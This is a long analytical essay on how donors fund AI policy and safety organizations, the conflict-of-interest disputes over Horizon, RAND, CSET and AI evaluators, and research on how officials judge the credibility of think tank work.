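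Quincy's researchers acknowledge that none of their data implies causation. *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023), an earlier brief for the institute, found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war in Ukraine, but did not try to establish the cause. The institute also chose which donors to track partly based on its own views on military policy. Its database leaves out private foundations and individual donors, so a similar database for AI would miss most of the money that critics complain about.

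The 2025 brief also describes several cases where leaked emails reveal more than a donor list could. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $250,000 for a private report on an arms control agreement that had made it harder for the United Arab Emirates to import drones. The head of CNAS sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. This exchange is good evidence that a donor influenced the choice of topic, but it does not establish that CNAS reached a conclusion it didn't believe.

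In another case, the Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument.

The closest case to an altered finding involves the Center for American Progress (CAP). After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, CAP drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia. CAP had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. After an email exchange with CAP's national security experts, the final statement asked the United States only to take further steps to "reassess" the relationship. The donor may not have been the reason for the change, because people who work on foreign policy have other reasons to be cautious about a US ally.

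Opinion polls suggest that the public cares about experts' motives and funding. In a 2022 survey cited in the brief, 48 percent of Americans considered think tank staff and other policy experts valuable to society, compared with 82 percent for doctors. The most common reason for doubting an expert was suspicion of a hidden agenda, followed closely by a lack of openness about funding. People's stated reasons may not predict how they react to an actual report, and legislators' staff may react differently from the public.

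An institute that names its donors is easier to investigate and criticize than one that keeps them secret, because critics can use what it discloses. Politico's reporting on AI groups, for example, drew partly on information that Open Philanthropy and Horizon had published on their own websites.

### Who pays for work on AI

Work on AI safety and policy depends heavily on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gives mainly on behalf of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants for technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by Coefficient Giving, reports that this year's commitments are on track to exceed $1 billion, about six times the 2024 figure. Much of this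 pays for technical research, so the totals are a poor measure of what policy organizations receive.

Coefficient considers it part of its job to help create organizations that it thinks are missing, and it recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new group that will work on aligning AI systems with human intentions. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that safety infrastructure such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Donors have reason to overstate their own importance, but Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

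To speed up its grants, Coefficient now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is useful when AI changes every few months, but this process also means that one or two people's view of what is promising can determine whether an organization opens, unless another donor will fund the projects they reject.

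Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and prominent critic of the AI safety movement, mapped the movement's funding in October 2026. She attributed about $2.03 billion of the $2.88 billion total, or 70 percent, to Coefficient. The total combines money already given with projected sums, so it is neither a record of past spending nor an annual budget. The share also depends on which groups she chose to include. Coefficient's own figures suggest that the amount is at least plausible, since its AI commitments for 2024 to 2026 come to about $1.5 billion.

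Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story on a report by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. The report claims that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and that donors have pledged another $37.8 billion. Even without the pledges, this total is twice the one published by another critic of the same movement. Anyone who quotes such a figure should explain which organizations and years it covers.

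Coefficient is becoming less dependent on its founders. Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. About four-fifths still came from one couple. A wider group of donors would reduce that concentration, but the same grantmakers would still advise on where much of the money goes.

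The new donors may include many employees and early investors of AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to list their shares when Smith published the interview with Berger in September 2026. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of those assets each year, Berger said, American philanthropy would gain roughly $40 billion a year across all causes. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts that tens of billions of dollars will reach causes that effective altruists favour, which also include global health and animal welfare. AI policy organizations would get only part of this, and the amount depends on share prices and the decisions of thousands of individuals.

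Companies and investors that want lighter rules also have large sums to spend. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic is among those donors, so the figure doesn't represent a single industry position. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports similar spending by the safety side. Election money and research grants pay for different things, so comparing the totals cannot show which side has more influence on policy.

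### The disputes over Horizon, RAND and CSET

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices that were writing AI legislation. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI for the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic, an AI company that AI rules would affect. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

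Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks from AI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy.

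Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document is some evidence that the programme's founders hoped to attract like-minded people, but it does not show that they turned others away. Comparing the views of accepted and rejected applicants would be a much better test.

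Later reporting gave both sides more evidence. The Washington Examiner found that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that one fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Many effective altruists and many national security hawks favour such controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the committee may simply have wanted the work done. Horizon answered that hosts direct all of its fellows' work and that its fellows and donors hold varied views. It had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI.

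The complaint about RAND partly concerned secrecy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both grants. Also in April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman told Politico that the proposal was not yet final and that strict rules prevented any funder from influencing RAND's analysis.

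The timing makes it unlikely that the grant produced the proposal. Politico describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist and Matheny as a luminary of the movement, so both probably held these concerns long before the grant. It is more likely that Open Philanthropy supported people who already agreed with it. Open Philanthropy had limited leverage over RAND as a whole, which received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018, according to Egeland and Pelopidas. It could have had much more leverage over a small AI team inside RAND.

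The Examiner also reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action. This is evidence that RAND influenced policy, though Matheny had an interest in claiming it did. It would be troubling if a donor had distorted the analyses, but influence alone doesn't show that, since good research is supposed to inform policy.

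CSET depended on one donor far more than RAND did. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021, almost all of its funding. A CSET spokeswoman told Politico that the centre kept complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms from AI. Researchers can have that freedom in every project and still know that their centre could close if one foundation stopped funding it.

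The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) extended the charge to the White House. Documents obtained under freedom of information law show that Matheny, who served there in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that arrangements like this let large AI companies shape policy from the inside.

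Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents support him on one point by showing that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month. The Examiner concedes that Buchanan's ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

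People also disagree about whose interests the donors' concerns serve. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on those companies and spare smaller ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had opposed licensing a few months earlier because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the researchers were simply delivering what Anthropic wanted, though it doesn't disprove Raji's economic argument.

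These reports establish who paid whom, who had worked where and, in the 2022 document, whom a funder hoped to attract. None shows, as a leaked draft might, that a donor changed the conclusions of an AI study. That missing evidence matters less for an organization's reputation than for whether its research is true. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) described how David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research on funding to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. This argument allowed him to dismiss the whole movement without disputing any of its papers.

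### Evaluators and the value of AI shares

Critics of evaluators such as METR fear that AI companies have captured their inspectors. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole system, in which, he says, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among them. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and worked at CSET and a grantmaking charity before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

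Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some investors have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their views. He answers that the funding structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust that structure. METR can also point out that it took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents and told readers how OpenAI had used its right to redact the report. These precautions address a company's influence over one investigation, but Bak-Coleman is asking about the donors who fund the field.

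The comparison with oil is persuasive about how the funding looks, but it is less helpful in predicting which way the findings would lean. People would expect a charity linked to Shell to play down the dangers of oil, whereas Sacks accuses the AI safety network of exaggerating danger. Both suspicions might be right about different reports, but a critic who wants to prove bias has to say which way the findings will lean before looking at them.

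SaferAI rates companies' safety practices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on Substack, reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The essay accepts SaferAI's three downgrades as a sign that its ratings are not simply friendly, but still objects to the arrangement, comparing it to an early investor in a drug company funding the institute that tests the company's drug. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure, but not evidence that any of SaferAI's ratings are wrong.

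Some critics who worry about AI and are not industry allies have reached a similar view of the donors. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. For campaigners who want to stop AI development, a funder whose donors have grown rich from it is a doubtful partner, however sincere its staff. Berger rejects the suggestion that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", and told Smith that Coefficient lacked the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

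Moskovitz has tried to remove his conflict of interest. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity. The charity can still profit from those shares, although he no longer can. Stan (2026) concludes more generally in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

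If a damning evaluation cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, a charity holding $500 million of its shares would have $50 million less to give away, which is more than Redwood's 2025 grant. An evaluator could notice this without any threat from a donor. Stock market listings could weaken this connection by making it easier for charities to sell their AI shares and buy other stocks. A charity that sold early would protect its grantees' independence, but it would have less money to give them if the AI shares kept rising.

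## How officials judge the source of policy research

Attacks on an organization's donors work only if people trust its research less once they know who funds it. Political scientists have tested a closely related idea by giving officials the same text under different authors' names. A source effect is any resulting difference in how readers judge the text. The best evidence comes from Canadian civil servants, who rated research on wages and taxes. No published experiment appears to have used the names of AI policy organizations, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

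### Ratings by congressional staff and journalists

A simpler method is to ask people what they think of particular think tanks. Rich reports surveys of congressional staff and journalists from 1993 and 1997. Respondents rated think tanks' influence in both years, and in 1997 they also rated credibility and ideology. Rich broke down the influence ratings of Brookings and Heritage by respondent group, which is sensible because aides and reporters see different parts of a think tank's work.

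*Political Credibility*, the chapter on these surveys, explains why the producer of a study might matter so much. Congress had expanded its own research agencies since 1970, and consulting firms and interest groups were also producing more studies. Many people in Washington had concluded that "you can't really play in the policy game unless you have a study". When every side has a study, officials need a way to choose between them, and the quickest is to check the author's name.

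Asking separately about influence and credibility was important, because a respondent who rates a think tank's influence is mostly describing its effect on other people. In 1997, a Democratic aide who thought Heritage's papers on welfare were slanted might still have watched Republican members carry them into hearings, and so could have rated Heritage high for influence and low for credibility. A ranking of think tanks by influence therefore does not show which ones respondents trust.

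Politicians have praised Brookings and Heritage for different things. Lyndon Johnson admired Brookings's objective writing, while Newt Gingrich, in November 1994, praised Heritage's reach in "the war of ideas". Gingrich was describing Heritage's influence, so even someone who disliked everything it published could have agreed with him.

Republicans won control of Congress between the two surveys. A conservative think tank could have gained influence over those four years because its allies now chaired the committees, even if nobody's opinion of its research had improved. Credibility should depend less on elections, but Rich's credibility ranking covers only 1997.

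Two political scientists who praised Rich's book drew different lessons from it. Weaver wrote that think tanks' efforts to be timely and visible often reduce their credibility. James Savage of the University of Virginia wrote that think tanks that become more ideological and court the media "lose the very influence they seek". Weaver's claim is easier to defend, because a widely distrusted think tank can still influence its allies.

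Unlike Gilroy's count, the ideology ratings measure how ideological readers find each think tank, and credibility should depend on that impression. But the same people rated ideology and credibility, so the ratings alone can't show which judgement came first. An aide may distrust a think tank because it seems ideological, or call it ideological because she already dislikes its conclusions. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the think tank's name while keeping the conclusions the same.

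### Doberstein's experiment with author labels

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, studied how policy analysts in British Columbia's provincial government judge the source of research. These analysts read outside research and brief senior officials and ministers on it. Doberstein gave them excerpts from real studies on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets a couple reduce their tax by counting some of the higher earner's income as the other's. Academics had written some of the excerpts, and think tanks and research-based advocacy groups had written the rest.

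The analysts rated each excerpt as very credible, somewhat credible, somewhat not credible or not credible at all. Half of the analysts saw the true authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein randomly switched the names and left the text unchanged, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the names. The analysts did not know he was testing this. If he had asked them directly, many would probably have said that they judge research on its merits.

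In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein illustrates the results with one example from each side of politics. The right-wing example is a study by the Fraser Institute, a prominent think tank, on the effects of raising British Columbia's minimum wage. When analysts saw an excerpt under the institute's name, they gave it the lowest average credibility rating of all the minimum wage excerpts. When they believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 percent.

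In the other example, conversely, economists at the University of Toronto had written an excerpt that scored very highly under their own names. When it carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives (CCPA), a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent.

Odds are easy to misread because the same percentage fall in odds can mean different drops in probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of analysts would call a text at least somewhat credible under its real authors' names. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 68 percent fall leaves odds of 0.48, which is a chance of about 32 percent. If 90 percent had found the text credible to begin with, the same fall would leave about 74 percent.

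The Fraser result likewise means that the odds almost quadrupled, not that analysts found the text four times as credible. An increase of that size would raise a 30 percent chance to a little over 60 percent. The two effects are also closer in size than the figures of 300 and 68 suggest, because one label multiplied the odds by nearly four and the other divided them by about three. Since the two texts also differed, these examples are poor evidence that analysts punished the right more than the left.

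Across all the excerpts, analysts found academic research the most credible, followed by research from think tanks and then from advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress. Doberstein's summary gives the percentages without a sample size or margins of error, so their direction deserves more weight than their exact size.

*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports a replication of the experiment in three more provincial governments, those of Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, with a larger sample and further randomization. Academic research again had a large advantage, and analysts gave much less credibility to sources they saw as more ideological. Doberstein ran both experiments, and the participants in both were Canadian provincial analysts, so a test by other researchers on a different kind of official would add more than a repeat in another province.

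The two examples don't show how much of the penalty was for being a think tank and how much was for having an ideology, because attributing a text to the CCPA instead of the University of Toronto changes both. If analysts distrust think tanks as such, careful neutrality will help a think tank that declares no ideology only a little, but if they mainly distrust ideology, it could be trusted almost as much as a university.

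### Whether it is reasonable to judge by the name

In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein said that people expect civil servants to examine evidence objectively, but that many take shortcuts and give academics "a free pass". He was more sympathetic to analysts in Public Health Post, where he called it prudent to doubt organizations whose findings always seem to match their ideology, although he suspected that analysts went too far and neglected the evidence itself. He thought the bigger danger was that people would treat think tank reports as primary research when most are basically advocacy.

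Officials have a good reason to consider the source of policy research. A short excerpt leaves out most of what a reader would need to check it, including the data and any studies that the author chose to ignore. For example, if an analyst reads that a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs, and the author is an institute that has opposed every previous increase, she has some reason to suspect that it left out contrary research.

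An analyst should discount an institute's study more if the institute's work is often wrong, but Doberstein did not measure how often it is. His experiment shows that the analysts relied heavily on the names of sources, but not whether they relied on them too much. Academics have biases as well, and Doberstein notes that they may leave contradictory or null results unpublished.

Because the source of research affects how readers judge it, think tanks also have a reason to use an academic's name, as one did in Tchilingirian's study. Readers who treat an academic's name as a sign of quality are easier to mislead when authors know they do this.

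Doberstein also measured only what analysts believed. An analyst who doubts a Fraser Institute paper may still have to summarize it for a minister who likes its conclusion.

### What officials weigh besides the author

A recent American experiment suggests that careful methods may do little to earn trust for a little-known organization. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 local officials for the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. Each official saw four tables that compared two imaginary programmes, such as two ways of preventing evictions. The tables listed 15 features of each programme and its evaluation, including the method, the number of participants, the results, the cost and the local politics. The researchers varied these features at random and asked which programme, if either, the official would recommend.

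Officials cared most about how well a programme had worked. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend one with a large effect than one with no effect. The quality of the evidence mattered far less. Officials were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme tested by a randomized experiment, the strongest of the four methods, than one tested by a focus group, in which participants discuss their experiences, and that difference could easily have been chance. Increasing the number of participants from about 20 to about 5,000 added 3.2 points. Favourable local politics, such as a supportive city council, added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics.

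Officials also rated evaluations that reported large effects as more rigorous, even though the researchers had assigned the effects at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6 percent to 5 percent is a 17 percent reduction, but a change of only one percentage point.

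The sample may not represent local officials well. The researchers drew on a list of nearly 228,000 local government employees, and only 0.7 percent responded. About 72 percent of the participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and only 2.5 percent held elected office. Officials with more research experience seemed to care more about methods, but most of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

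The 15 features did not include the author or the institution. Officials may well use names because they can't or won't assess methods, but nobody has shown this, because neither this experiment nor the Canadian one varied both the source and the method. A future experiment that did could show whether officials favor a randomized trial from an unknown institute over a focus group from Harvard.

AI policy organizations often lack the information these officials valued most, which is the size of a policy's effect. Researchers evaluating an eviction programme can count how many people kept their homes, but those proposing licences for the most powerful AI models can't count the disasters that similar licences have prevented, because governments have little experience with them. Officials then have to rely on something else, and likely substitutes are the author's reputation, political support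 and ease of implementation. An organization can at least write about the last two. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify nearly 16,000 research documents on policy and found that fewer than 12 percent discussed the political context.

### Whom legislators listen to about AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) provides the closest survey evidence on AI. In late 2021, the survey was sent to all 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 legislative offices responded, or about 2 percent. Respondents ranked seven groups by how important it was for policymakers to listen to them on AI. "Academic researchers and think tanks" were a single group. The other six were private companies, advocacy groups, the public, the media, the federal government and international bodies.

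For AI policy in general, Democrats ranked this group second on average and Republicans ranked it third. Both parties ranked it second on AI's ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition. The parties disagreed much more about companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

These rankings are mildly encouraging for AI policy organizations, but they can't show how much of the goodwill was meant for think tanks, because the group also includes university researchers. A state senator thinking of a computer science professor at the local university would have given the same answer as one thinking of Heritage, yet Canadian analysts rated the two kinds of source very differently. Legislators also said whom policymakers should listen to, which may differ from whom they believe when a bill comes up.

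Jacobson and colleagues also compared two AI bills in Colorado. In 2021 the legislature voted along party lines for a bill on insurers' use of AI. Insurance associations testified against it and civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, but no academics testified. A year later, a bill restricting the use of facial recognition by police and schools won more Republican votes. Six academics testified, all in favour. They may have helped, but the second bill also dealt with a different subject and faced only two opposing witnesses, so the comparison can't show how much the academics contributed.

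*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received factual information about AI with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Every email also invited them to a webinar. The researchers then counted who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

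*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the academic article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control email and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so 100 responses would become 128 and 134. The researchers treat expert information and stories as equally effective.

The think tank was the same in every email, so the experiment can't show whether the source affected legislators' responses. It also measured only attention, and a legislator may open a fact sheet without believing it. Legislators were less interested in the control email, which introduced the think tank, than in the emails about AI. That is a useful warning to new organizations, although part of the gap may be because the control email offered less to click on.

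Both studies of legislators took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At that time, few legislators had much reason to know the names of AI organizations. Jacobson and colleagues think AI has since become a more partisan issue, as lobbying grew more organized and legislators moved from vague concerns to specific rules. Officials may now have stronger opinions about the organizations behind policy research.

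### What the Canadian results predict for AI organizations

Doberstein's participants were Canadian civil servants, who work for whichever party wins. Congressional aides work for one politician, and some may see an ideological label as a recommendation. A conservative senator's aide who receives a paper from the free-market R Street Institute may trust it more because of the name. Doberstein's results should therefore apply better to analysts at agencies such as the Commerce Department than to congressional aides.

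Source effects could be larger or smaller for AI policy because the subject is different. Provincial analysts probably knew something about wages and taxes and could partly judge the argument for themselves. Officials are less able to judge technical work on AI, so its source would affect their judgment more. But people have argued about the minimum wage for generations, and analysts knew which side the Fraser Institute was on. Fewer officials know which side of an AI dispute an organization is on, so the penalty for ideology could be smaller.

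The best-supported prediction is that officials find research more credible when it comes from a university-affiliated organization. If an agency analyst received the same paper on chip exports from Georgetown's CSET and from IAPS, which is not affiliated with a university, she would probably find the Georgetown version more credible. But an official who distrusts universities might prefer IAPS, and one who had read about CSET's dependence on a single foundation might discount both.

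Officials will probably also find AI policy organizations less credible if they seem ideological, though it is harder to say what officials will count as an ideology in this field. R Street and AI Now fit familiar political labels, but an official could see concern about catastrophic risks as either a scientific judgement or the creed of a movement. News stories that tie an organization to effective altruism encourage the second view. If officials accept that view, an institute with a neutral mission statement could lose about as much credibility as the CCPA did.

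The experiments are least informative about organizations that officials do not recognize. Canadian analysts reacted to the Fraser Institute because they knew about it. Most AI policy organizations are far less familiar, and even famous think tanks are little known outside politics. In a survey of 1,217 American adults described in Cast From Clay's *New research*, only 9 percent could name any think tank, and Heritage came first with 5.7 percent. No sound recent survey appears to measure how much the public trusts particular think tanks.

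An official who has never heard of an organization might treat it as neutral, or be suspicious because it has no track record. She might also judge the organization by its name, since "institute" and "center" sound academic whatever the organization does. If she searches for it online, her opinion may depend on whether the first result is a technical paper or an article about the organization's donors.

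| Organization | What an official may know from the name | Predicted effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | It belongs to Georgetown University | Advantage |
| RAND | It has long done research for the government | Probably better than most think tanks |
| R Street, AI Now | It favours free markets, or limits on large companies | Penalty, except among officials who agree |
| IAPS, GovAI | Very little | Uncertain |
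| METR | Very little, or that it works closely with AI companies | Uncertain |

Doberstein's labels covered academics, think tanks and advocacy groups, but not companies or people who work closely with them, so they left out the type of source in the last row. Republican state legislators were much more willing than Democrats to listen to companies, which suggests that an official's party could affect how they see METR's closeness to OpenAI. But the legislators ranked companies themselves, and officials may react differently to an evaluator that criticizes companies.

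Researchers could test these predictions fairly easily by giving agency analysts and congressional aides the same two-page brief on reporting AI accidents, with copies attributed to CSET, RAND, IAPS, METR, an AI company and an institute that doesn't exist. Ratings of the invented institute would show how officials treat a name they can't know anything about. The researchers could then ask each person which real organizations they recognized and whether they would pass the brief on to their boss.

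## How publicity and timing affect the use of research

A congressional aide who reads a paper on AI accidents in January, before her senator has taken a position, may change her mind about what a bill should require. If she first reads it in June, a week before the vote, she will probably search it for sentences that support the position the senator has already announced.

For much of the twentieth century, political scientists concentrated on the first use. Rich quotes one of them, John Kingdon, who wrote that research affects a "general climate of ideas" and so shapes officials' thinking over many years. In Kingdon's account, experts gather data and refine proposals, and politicians, interest groups and journalists then fight over the results. Rich objects that many experts now join the fight, and that some even broker the compromises.

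They also get more press attention than colleagues who stay out of it. From January to April 2002, as Congress prepared to renew the welfare law, the Washington Post referred to four think tanks a total of 12 times in connection with welfare reform. It referred to Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin a total of two times, though all four had well-known welfare scholars. Rich calls this a crude indication, and 14 references are too few to prove much.

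Legislators need research to explain their votes and answer opponents. But an official who quotes a paper for this purpose may have learned nothing from it and may not even believe it.

### Which think tanks get noticed, and for what

Rich (2001), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media*, recorded how often a sample of 66 think tanks appeared in congressional testimony and in three national newspapers from 1991 to 1995. He then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a think tank mattered when the others were held constant. Think tanks based in Washington had some advantage in visibility, as did those without an identifiable ideology. Those with a reputation for credibility were also more visible than ideological ones that marketed themselves heavily.

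Rich also found that congressional staff and journalists slightly favoured the more credible and less ideological think tanks when they wanted guidance on an issue or a news story. They turned to the ideological, marketing-oriented ones more often when they wanted to build support for an idea, in staged hearings or on newspapers' opinion pages.

A staged hearing can look like any other in a simple count of testimony. Suppose a committee chairman has decided to abolish a housing programme and invites a think tank analyst who agrees with him, along with three groups that have campaigned against the programme. The analyst's testimony counts the same as that of an analyst whom another chairman invited to explain why rents were rising. In the book, Rich therefore looked at who testified alongside each think tank, and sorted press citations by type.

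The advantage for credible think tanks was small, and its cause is uncertain. Staff may call Brookings because they trust it, but some of that trust may come from seeing its name so often. Rich also judged the evidence mixed on whether having more expert organizations had made decisions better informed.

Money and location also affect how much press coverage think tanks get. The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy* summarizes a study by Rich and Weaver of how six national newspapers covered 51 think tanks in their news and opinion pages. In five of the papers, Brookings, Heritage and AEI were the three most cited and together had at least a third of all mentions. In the sixth, the conservative Washington Times, Brookings came fifth. Think tanks based in Washington received from 69 percent of mentions in the New York Times to 86 percent in USA Today. Think tanks that worked on state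 issues were the fastest-growing type, but got less than 2 percent of mentions in five of the papers.

Heritage had a budget of $24.2 million in 1996, 11 times that of the liberal Worldwatch Institute. Rich and Weaver concluded that Washington think tanks that were not liberal found it easier to raise money, and that the money made them more visible. Conservative think tanks received 29 percent of mentions in the New York Times and 62 percent in the Washington Times. Liberal ones received no more than 13 percent in any of the papers.

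Rich's finding that ideology was a disadvantage is consistent with two of the three most cited think tanks, Heritage and AEI, being conservative. Both were also large and based in Washington, and the regression compares think tanks that are similar in such respects. A well-funded ideological think tank can get far more coverage than a poorly funded neutral one and still get less than a neutral one of its own size.

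AI policy organizations may depend less on being based in Washington. Much of the news about AI comes from companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a reporter covering them may find it easier to reach an evaluator at METR, in Berkeley, than a fellow at Brookings.

### Health care reform from 1980 to 1994

Rich's book describes the role of experts in three policy fights: health care reform in the 1990s, the rewrite of telecommunications law completed in 1996, and the 2001 tax cut. Health care shows most clearly how the use of research changes over time, because the main idea was more than a decade old when Congress took it up.

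Alain Enthoven, a Stanford economist, proposed what became known as managed competition in his 1980 book *Health Plan*, and he and Richard Kronick set out a newer version in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1989. An employer, government body or purchasing cooperative would choose health plans for a large group of people and set rules for the plans. Insurers would have to compete on price and quality, and could no longer profit by avoiding sick customers.

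Officials had other plans to choose from. In 1989 Stuart Butler and Edmund Haislmaier of Heritage published *A National Health Care System for America*, which proposed requiring households to buy insurance. In 1991 the Urban Institute published a book on the options. Few politicians had committed to a detailed plan at this stage, so a good argument could still determine which plans they considered.

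Managed competition then gained powerful supporters. Enthoven and other experts met insurance and hospital executives in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, to refine it, and the New York Times promoted it in editorials. In February 1992 John Garamendi, California's insurance commissioner, proposed a version that combined competition with a limit on total spending. Bill Clinton adopted a similar approach during that year's presidential campaign.

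Hacker's *The Road to Nowhere* traces the idea from experts to industry leaders and politicians, and finally into Clinton's 1993 proposal, where it took "a new and unexpected form". Enthoven's research had helped set the terms of the debate, but he had no control over the bill, and he opposed the proposal, which included limits on premiums.

Commentary became more prominent once the bill existed. Elizabeth McCaughey, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, attacked the plan in the Wall Street Journal in September 1993 and at greater length in the New Republic the following February. In the second article, "No Exit", she warned that the bill would stop people from going outside the system to buy the care they wanted. The White House answered that the bill expressly allowed people to buy any health services they chose. McCaughey replied in the New Republic three weeks after "No Exit" appeared.

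Opponents quoted "No Exit" widely, and it won a National Magazine Award. By the end of 1994 the bill had failed and New York's voters had elected McCaughey lieutenant governor. The New Republic later disowned the article. Within months, McCaughey had gained the visibility and political access that Enthoven's approach took years to produce, but her standing with health policy specialists suffered. It is hard to say how much the article contributed to the bill's defeat, because insurers also advertised against the plan, Republicans had strong reasons to defeat it, and Democrats were divided.

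Early research can also stay in use after its authors stop supporting it. In 2010, Congress passed a law requiring most Americans to have health insurance. Butler and Haislmaier had proposed a version of that requirement at the Heritage Foundation 21 years earlier, but Heritage opposed the law.

### Telecommunications, taxes and welfare
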